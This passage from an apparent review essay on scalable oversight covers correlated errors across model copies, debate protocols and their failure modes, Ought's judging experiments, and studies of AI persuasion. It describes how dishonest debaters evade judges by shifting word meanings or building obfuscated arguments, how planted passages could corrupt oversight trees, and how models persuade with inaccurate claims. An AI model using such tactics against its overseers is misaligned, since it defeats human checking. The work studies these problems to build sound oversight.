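Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

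But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two versions failed together. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The first shared faults examined all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one class. In one case, several programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line remembered that the angle at one of the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

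The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might need more versions than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Nobody was trying to mislead the programmers. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and an attacker would look for parts like these. The question has become practical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

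Testing can reveal dependence between copies but can't easily rule it out. If two copies each fail on one question in a million, independence predicts that they fail together on one in a trillion. Checking this directly would take trillions of questions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that need to be this reliable.

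Using different models would help against faults that only one of them has. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to be more useful against a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted in a model, than against messages that bypass the safety training of many models. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas a single message may already work on all of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more alike than people's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer were especially likely to share errors.

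Randomising the wording of a question is the easiest way to make copies differ. Suppose 10 per cent of the possible phrasings mislead any copy that reads them. If three copies read the same phrasing, they all fail together 10 per cent of the time. If each reads a phrasing chosen separately at random, a majority fails only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if most phrasings mislead, using separate phrasings makes a majority more likely to fail, as adding copies does in the 60 per cent example. Rewording also doesn't help against a false claim that is convincing however it is phrased.

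None of these changes gives the reviewers new evidence. Three different people with three different models may all believe the supplier's document if it is the only source they have. A laboratory test of a sample from the weak batch would help more than another reader, because the supplier's prose can't change the result. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that more samples can correct for random noise in human answers, but systematic errors require different questions.

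The post also sketches a way to handle systematic errors in debates between AI systems. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overwrite the human's answers to any set of questions up to that share, so the defender can win only with an argument that would survive those errors. However, trained debaters might steer towards the questions people get wrong, which could be rare in ordinary life but common in the debate.

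A reader raised another problem. The questions that bear on one claim may be such a small share of all possible questions that the attacker can overwrite the answers to every one of them. An honest debater could then lose even when people would have answered those questions correctly. The assumption would allow this for the bridge, since questions about one supplier's steel are a very small share of what engineers are likely to ask.

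## Questioning separated copies to expose inconsistent answers

Investigators with two suspects often put them in separate rooms and ask each about details, such as who drove and where they stopped for petrol. Truthful suspects agree without trying, but those who invented their story agree only on the parts they rehearsed. The same method can be used on copies of a node in a tree of questions. Comparing the copies' answers can expose a lie even if every copy is lying, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. The comparison doesn't help if the supplier's passage has convinced every copy of the same falsehood, because their answers will then match.

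### Following one disputed claim

Most work on this idea concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way of training models. In this zero-sum game, two models take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

In the bridge review, an advocate might claim that the design is safe because the girders, the foundations and the steel are all sound. A critic disputes the claim about the steel. The advocate supports it by claiming that all twelve batches pass, the critic disputes the batch that reached 310, and the judge looks up one number. In the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, HCH would visit every node, while a debate follows a single path through seven of them. The judge can trust the result only if an honest critic can tell which claim to dispute at each level and the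 advocate can't go back on its earlier claims.

### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

At OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems and described the results in *Writeup* (2020). They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early debates did not work reliably even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers. New rules made the debaters settle one narrow claim at a time, but dishonest debaters could still change what their words meant.

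Suppose the advocate argues that the weak batch passes because it has a strength of 480 and the design requires 355. If "strength" means breaking strength, the number is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the requirement is for yield strength. If it means yield strength, the conclusion would follow, but the number is false. The advocate can avoid both objections by switching meanings. When the critic disputes the number, the advocate says it meant breaking strength, and when the critic disputes the conclusion, it says it meant yield strength. In the physics debates, one debater did this with "the iceberg", which sometimes included the air bubble inside the ice and sometimes didn't. The honest debater often could not explain the trick to the judge in the 250 characters allowed for an argument.

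Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination:

1. The critic picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it, such as "Do you mean breaking strength or yield strength?"
2. A copy of the advocate answers, exactly as the advocate was when it had just made that statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the critic will attack.
3. The critic may put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
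4. If the copies consistently answer "breaking strength", the critic disputes the conclusion. If they consistently answer "yield strength", it disputes the number. If their answers differ, it shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. Barnes and colleagues found that it seemed to help in practice, though they expected that a clever mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. A debater that refuses to say what it means by a vague term should at least find it harder to use that term later, because the critic can quote the refusal.

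Human debaters need a substitute for the copy of a model that a computer can save at any point. One suggestion was to have each debater's partner wait outside the room. If the critic suspects that the advocate has changed its story, the advocate's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The critic's partner then sees both answers, and the critic wins the debate if the partner correctly guesses which one came from outside. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater whose chance of winning is below half would gain by making the accusation. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

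They also worried that the game might never stabilize during training. A debater benefits from being predictable to its own saved copies, so that their answers match, but unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where a pair loses unless both partners make the same move.

A tree could use the same device against manipulation. Before the contractor leaf opens the supplier's document, its parent could save a copy of the leaf and ask the copy what result would make it reject a batch. If the leaf later applies a different standard, the parent can see that something in the document changed the leaf's standard. This would catch a passage that persuades the leaf to lower its standard, but not one that persuades it to misreport the number.

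### Why separation lets a weak judge check more

Complexity theorists studied a similar situation long before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions an extremely powerful but untrusted prover. Around 1990, theorists showed that one prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Two provers that can't communicate with each other can do so for any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but which a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and almost certainly more, though nobody has proved that it is larger.

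A single prover sees all the questions in order and can make each false answer fit its earlier ones. Two provers in separate rooms can't coordinate this way, because neither sees what the verifier has asked the other. To be sure their answers match, they have to fix an answer to every possible question in advance. The full list may be far too long to write down, but the verifier can get any answer on it by asking the corresponding question.

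Debate follows the same pattern. Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate reaches PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues argued that cross-examination extends it to NEXP. To see why, suppose a dishonest debater misstates the result of a computation with about a million (2²⁰) steps. It must state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. At least one half of the computation must contain an error, so the honest debater picks that half and the process repeats. After twenty rounds only one step remains, and the judge checks it.

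This works as long as the judge can read the contents of the memory. If they are longer than the whole debate, the dishonest debater can only describe them loosely and, as with "strength", can change what its description of the midpoint means depending on which half its opponent attacks. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for a single digit of the memory at a particular step. That copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it has to answer from one fixed record of the computation. The honest debater can find the error in that record, and the judge reads only the few digits around it.

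The judge may need to read surprisingly little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made up of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits. (They call this procedure cross-examination as well, although it involves no earlier copies.)

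These results all assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find an error in a record of any length. Real debaters sometimes know that an argument is wrong but can't locate the error.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes noticed this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one jet would go further, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

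Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), named this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many sub-claims, a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which. Their simplest illustration is a huge number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater denies this by claiming that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is far beyond its computing power. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again.

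Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, ten random checks find it

10/1,000 = 1 per cent

of the time. To find it half the time, the judge would have to check 500 steps, and to find it 95 per cent of the time, 950. At that point a debate saves almost nothing compared with checking the whole argument. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, ten checks would find at least one about 65 per cent of the time. Random checks therefore work for short arguments, and for long ones that stay correct unless many of their steps fail.

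The verifier in a two-prover proof also makes only a few checks, but the provers have to encode their record in a mathematical form that spreads a single error to many places. An argument about steel or icebergs has no such form. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because every copy of the dishonest debater sincerely reports that each step is probably right, so their answers don't conflict.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are honest. A critic can always claim that an honest argument contains a flaw somewhere, and the judge then sees almost the same thing as in an obfuscated argument, where nearly every step is also correct. Even an honest debater who is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 steps should be only 37 per cent sure that all of them are correct, if its errors are independent. In the trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for their physics questions,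 judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, a requirement the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime-factor example would be a problem in practice, because a judge can see that testing whether a number is prime is easier than factoring it. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and those arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones. They believed the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. A tree can accept a false answer because it follows from 1,000 sub-answers that each look sound, even if no node is working against its task.

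A 2024 protocol addresses this by making the debater write out its whole argument in steps a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be impossibly long even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer expect the honest side to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only has to put reasonable probabilities on her claims. The debate runs roughly as follows:

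1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the original claim was too high or too low. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from his new probabilities and combines them. Alice wins or loses according to how far the result lies from his earlier estimate, and in which direction.
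4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. At the bottom, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities. The evidence for this judgement comes from a copy of Alice that has seen nothing of the debate.

The last step separates copies much as cross-examination does. Because this copy doesn't know which path the debate took, Alice can't invent evidence to suit that path, so her answers at the bottom have to come from one consistent body of evidence.

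To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice's false claim rests on 1,000 small claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the main claim is false and gives each small claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the checks between rounds. At the bottom, she can bet that a small claim is more likely to be true than the 99.9 per cent Bob gave it. She wins 0.001 of the stake 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 of it the other time, so she breaks even on average. In an ordinary debate, Bob would almost always lose because he could not point to the flaw.

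Bob can't win against an honest Alice just by being pessimistic. If he calls a true claim unlikely, he must either stay pessimistic until a person contradicts him or change his estimates along the way, and Alice gains either way. The stakes rise each round so that this gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

The theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how sensitive Alice's conclusions are to errors in her sub-claims. An honest Alice who knows the answers to all her sub-claims earns at least

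1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, however powerful Bob is. An Alice whose answers are right on a proportion *P* of questions earns on average at most

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

against a suitable Bob, where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, honesty earns about 0.0039. An Alice who is right 60 per cent of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus the margin, so honesty pays better as long as the margin is below about 0.0016.

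Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound how much more computing power a suitable Bob needs than Alice. The bound grows with 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split. That term is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts at a time. Their proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases where people need debate. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. Because Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

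### Arguments that one error can overturn

Under the theorem, an honest Alice can be rewarded properly only if her argument is stable. Suppose an error affects each sub-claim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if such errors change its conclusion with probability at most ρε, whatever pattern they follow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, each would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would always change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps can fail because of one wrong step. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong and the conclusion again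 always changes, so ρ is 1,000.

If an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject her even though both debaters know she is right, because it can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this natural for fuzzy human judgements, since a conclusion that depends on hundreds of rough estimates all being right deserves suspicion. They suggest using software to mechanically check mathematical proofs, which do depend on every step.

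The bridge falls between these cases. The claim "All twelve batches pass" is false if one batch fails, so its ρ is 12, and a safety review consists largely of claims like this. An engineer could make the argument more stable by designing the bridge so that other girders carry the load if one fails, which would also make the bridge safer. Without those spare girders, rearranging the argument would not give it this stability.

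The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Even the corrected guarantee covers only average rewards over many questions. It gives Alice a reason to be honest during training, but doesn't ensure the right verdict on any particular bridge.

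*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, and ten random checks among the 66 will find an error about 96 per cent of the time. If she says that only 50 do, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks would find it only 20 per cent of the time. Bob may reject this second argument for its sensitivity alone, without finding an error.

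Over d rounds, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, this is about one in 1,000, even if every claim splits into 99 sub-claims and the tree has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions but assuming nothing about how their answers relate to one another. To handle more delicate arguments, designers would have to find usable structure in those answers.

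None of these results come from tests on real models. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave some evidence that debate helps weak language-model judges, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues still describe using their protocol's ideas with language models as an open question. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom to choose which claims they make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a debater can keep winning while its choice among acceptable claims conveys something else to the judge, for example that poor maintenance is to blame for an unsafe bridge.

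In their proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues also treat a person's answer to the smallest question as correct by definition. If the disputed page is the supplier's document and its passage sways the judge, the judge's answer still counts as the truth, and an honest debater who contradicts it loses.

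## Experiments with people: judging one step at a time, and being persuaded

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the non-profit research organisation Ought tested how reliably people judge small questions. It used factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. William Saunders, one of the researchers, had earlier worked out how little a low-bandwidth overseer may read.

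### Arguments about film reviews

An expert read a complete film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

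The judges never saw the review. Some read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely that subclaim was. At least four people judged each step.

Ought combined the judges' estimates by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step fails if the threshold is 50 per cent. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step failed.

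Ought analysed 49 argument trees, 24 with a true main claim and 25 with a false one, and collected 2,722 judgements at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 the argument had subclaims and an average of 4.2 steps. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

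| Depth | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, because Ought built 51 and left two out of the main analysis.)

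Ought cared most about precision, since accepting a false claim is the worse mistake. The precision of 0.91 may be inflated, though, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The depth-0 row shows that this kind of fitting can produce high precision even when judges have no evidence. Those judges' median estimate was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose between true and false they got only 20 of the 51 claims right. Yet the fitted settings gave them perfect precision, by accepting just two claims that both happened to be true. Two claims picked at random would both be true about 24 per cent of the time.

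Luck is a less likely explanation at depth 2. Someone who picked 11 of the 49 claims at random would include at most one false claim about once in 570 attempts. But Ought tried many settings, which made a lucky result more likely than that. Eleven claims is also a small sample, and finding ten of them true is compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from about 59 per cent to almost 100 per cent. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, precision dropped to about 60 per cent and accuracy to 59 per cent, compared with 51 per cent accuracy from rejecting every claim.

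The experiment also doesn't show that deeper arguments work better. Ought found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2, although some depth-2 judges could read more text. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and wrote claims to suit a depth-2 argument. Some judges also saw several steps of the same tree. Ought called the analysis exploratory and listed most of these flaws.

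### The high-school activists

One false claim, slightly simplified, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review:

- "activists are rich kids angry at their parents"
- "becomes a movie about slumming brats"

Both are genuine. A judge who sees only these words can reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from the rest of the review, where one of them is a college graduate.

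In the pattern Ought described, the quotations alone make the claim more than 60 per cent likely, while the whole review makes it less than 10 per cent likely. The odds go from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, so the text the judge can't see has to count against the claim by a factor of at least 13.5. The second expert had 200 characters of quotation to convey this, from a review that might run to 5,000. Quoting the line about the graduate wouldn't show how old the others were.

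The contractor leaf was in the same position, since it received "480" without the paragraph explaining it. An adversary who knows how the text will be split can look for sentences that mislead only when read alone.

In other trees, the argument was missing a link. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread. Judges accepted the argument, but the subclaims didn't connect his excitement with the politics, and he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out that the claim didn't follow from the subclaims, because the rules allowed only quotations. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims too, but had not yet tried it.

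Isolation also led judges to reject true claims. For example, one film review spends a paragraph on the small cruelties a woman called Ruth meets in a day, such as a driver blowing smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does, which is the same problem the translator faced.

### Judges who disagree

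Ought had expected several judges per step to smooth out occasional errors. Instead, it found that people disagreed widely about the same step. They also shared a bias towards believing the steps, which averaging doesn't correct. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent, even for steps supporting false claims.

The best depth-2 settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent. With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so a claim failed if any judge gave any of its steps less than about 23 per cent. The good precision came from relying on the most sceptical judge at each step.

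This rule becomes expensive as arguments grow. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgements. If a judge of a sound step gives a stray low estimate just 2.7 per cent of the time, the chance that a true claim survives all 32 is

0.973³² ≈ 0.42,

which matches the recall Ought measured. One more level of subclaims at the same rate of splitting would mean about 14 steps and 108 judgements, and only about 5 per cent of true claims would survive. Ought hoped to reach depth 5, where practically none would. Requiring two low estimates for the same step would let about 94 per cent of true claims through at depth 2, if low estimates were independent accidents. But it would also accept any false claim whose flaw only one judge had noticed.

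Under this rule, a single corrupted judge can block a true claim but can't get a false one accepted, because every sceptic would have to change his mind. This protection requires some sceptical judges, since copies of one generous judge would all miss the flaw. Ought's judges were different people, and the method caught flaws only because their judgments varied widely, though that variation also made it brittle.

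*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that oversight methods usually assume that one person can judge each small task correctly, although experts will probably still disagree about some of them. Splitting a task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. More recent experiments suggest that it is hard to help people judge well even without isolation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41 per cent to 58 per cent after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which aids for human judges gave no overall advantage over letting them consult the language model they were checking.

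### Ten minutes each

People in a tree must also do the work in pieces, and Ought had tried this earlier. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone who had never seen the problem. A typical easy puzzle asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

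The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, who made good progress but never got the right answer. At some point a single line of code had set a first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Nobody was trying to do harm, but finding the line would have taken more than ten minutes, so each player built on it.

This doesn't prove that splitting the work made the puzzles insoluble. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which would have been barely enough for some puzzles even without handovers. Some players might not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

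A relay also differs from a tree because each player inherits everything the earlier ones wrote. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending all ten of his minutes reading it. He got furthest when a predecessor had left a job he could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This supports splitting tasks into small questions, but it also shows how much the result depends on the person who writes the question.

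Ought ran tree-shaped experiments in the same months, with seven to ten people at a time answering reading-comprehension questions from American college entrance tests. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Most participants had 90 seconds for each piece of work, and the rush seemed to make the problems harder than necessary. Ought decided it would be better to give people more time and limit how much they could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters.

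### How far can a conversation move someone?

None of these experiments measured how a persuasive text affects its reader, but research on political persuasion has done so on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

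Some participants instead read a fixed 200-word message by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41 per cent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 per cent) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, or about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and when GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The inaccuracy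 seems to have been a by-product of the strategy, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

Two of the results bear on how a tree might encounter manipulative text. An adversary might tailor a passage to the person being copied, but giving the models information about their listener added less than half a point on average. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts did better. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least twelve candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and 0.6 for commercial ones. It tests, on a small scale, the method of the imagined program that writes ten thousand drafts for the foundations node. The gain from a dozen or so drafts was modest, and the result doesn't show how much ten thousand would add.

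A second series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments had 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

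The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments persuaded reliably better than the models. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In a tree where a node has to answer yes or no, whether a shift crosses the midpoint matters more than its size, because the parent node receives only the answer.

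The last experiment measured actions by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

After a median of ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That may be reassuring for elections, but a node works for only a few hours and returns its answer before the effect has had time to fade.

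### Do shorter messages help?

In one condition of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and response speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the models lost 4.2 points and did exactly as well as debaters who had spent a further eight hours training against them.

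Multiplying words per message by the number of messages roughly estimates how much each group of participants read. The comparison mixes two studies with different models and issues, so only the broad pattern means much.

| What participants read | Words in total | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed message (2025) | 200 | about 7 points |
| Conversation at human length and speed (2026) | about 350 | about 9.7 points |
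| Conversation without limits (2026) | about 1,900 | about 13.9 points |

Cutting the text by four-fifths removed less than a third of the effect. Replies were also slower when the text was cut, so the shorter length may explain only part of that reduction. A node that read ten replies at the 280-character limit proposed for answer filters would read 500 words, which is more than the 350 words here.

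One reason is that persuaders adapt. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, but about 3.4 per hundred words instead of 1.9. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, a model asked to be as brief as possible while still persuading did the same, using 52 per cent fewer words but making only about a third fewer claims. A version that had to avoid facts wrote more words, 829 compared with 588, but made only 7 claims instead of 18. This fits the earlier argument that restricting an answer's form can do more than restricting its length.

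If claims themselves persuade people, letting a node read only the numerical answer it asked for should remove most of this kind of influence. However, the evidence is partly correlational. Across 13 groups in the 2026 study, the number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether the claims persuaded people or merely made a case look strong. Also, none of the limits came near six words. The manipulative passage that worries people who study HCH might work through an unusual threat or a peculiar phrase, in which case the number of claims would not matter.

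The participants were also easier targets than a bridge reviewer should be. They were ordinary people taking paid surveys, and nobody had told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They were bad at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false. A reviewer who has been warned by the builders and can send sub-questions to check a claim should do better, but how much better is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though such a label is a weaker warning than telling the reviewer that a text may be an attack.

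*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most research of this kind concerns public policy and uses British or American participants. People may change their minds more easily about taxes than about whether 310 is less than 355. The studies also report averages over thousands of people, while a tree made from one person depends on how that person reacts to the worst text they receive.

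### A malicious expert in the tree

Neither the persuasion studies nor the film-review experiment tested what happens when someone tries to corrupt the nodes of a tree and spread the damage upwards. The persuasion studies had no tree: each participant read messages from a determined persuader and gave an opinion that nobody else relied on. The film-review experiment did have a tree, and an expert argued for each false claim, but that expert was trying to make the claim look true, not to turn the judges against their task.

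An earlier game, described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), came closer. Judges had to work out what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and one maliciously. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between an honest and a malicious reply. The malicious expert could therefore attack at every level, although the rules prevented both experts from misquoting the review.

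These judges had more warning than any participant in the persuasion studies, since they knew one of the two experts was lying. Even so, Ought could not show that the honest answer won reliably. It published no success rate, and some games never finished. In one, 22 people completed 195 pieces of work on 42 questions over more than two months without producing an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one branch of the tree, much as in a debate.

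The malicious expert sometimes benefited from mistakes, such as a judge misreading a question, so Ought began to consider giving each piece of work to several people and letting them vote. Saunders suggested having the experts write out their whole argument in advance so that judges could check it step by step. The film-review experiment combined both ideas, but without a malicious expert who could answer the judges' questions.

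## Separate contexts in language-model systems

A language model can use only information from its training and its context, the text it is given as input. This makes models easier to isolate than people. A program can start a fresh copy of the model with a single question in its context, then repeat the test without isolation for comparison.

### Hiding the original question

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning in one context and then chooses an answer. With separate contexts, the model first splits the question. For example, it splits "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?"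 into two questions about dates, and a fresh copy answers each one without seeing the original question. A final copy then reads the original question with the two dates and chooses an answer. In an intermediate method, the model splits the question but answers all the parts in one context.

They then repeated the test with a remark from the user that suggested a wrong answer.

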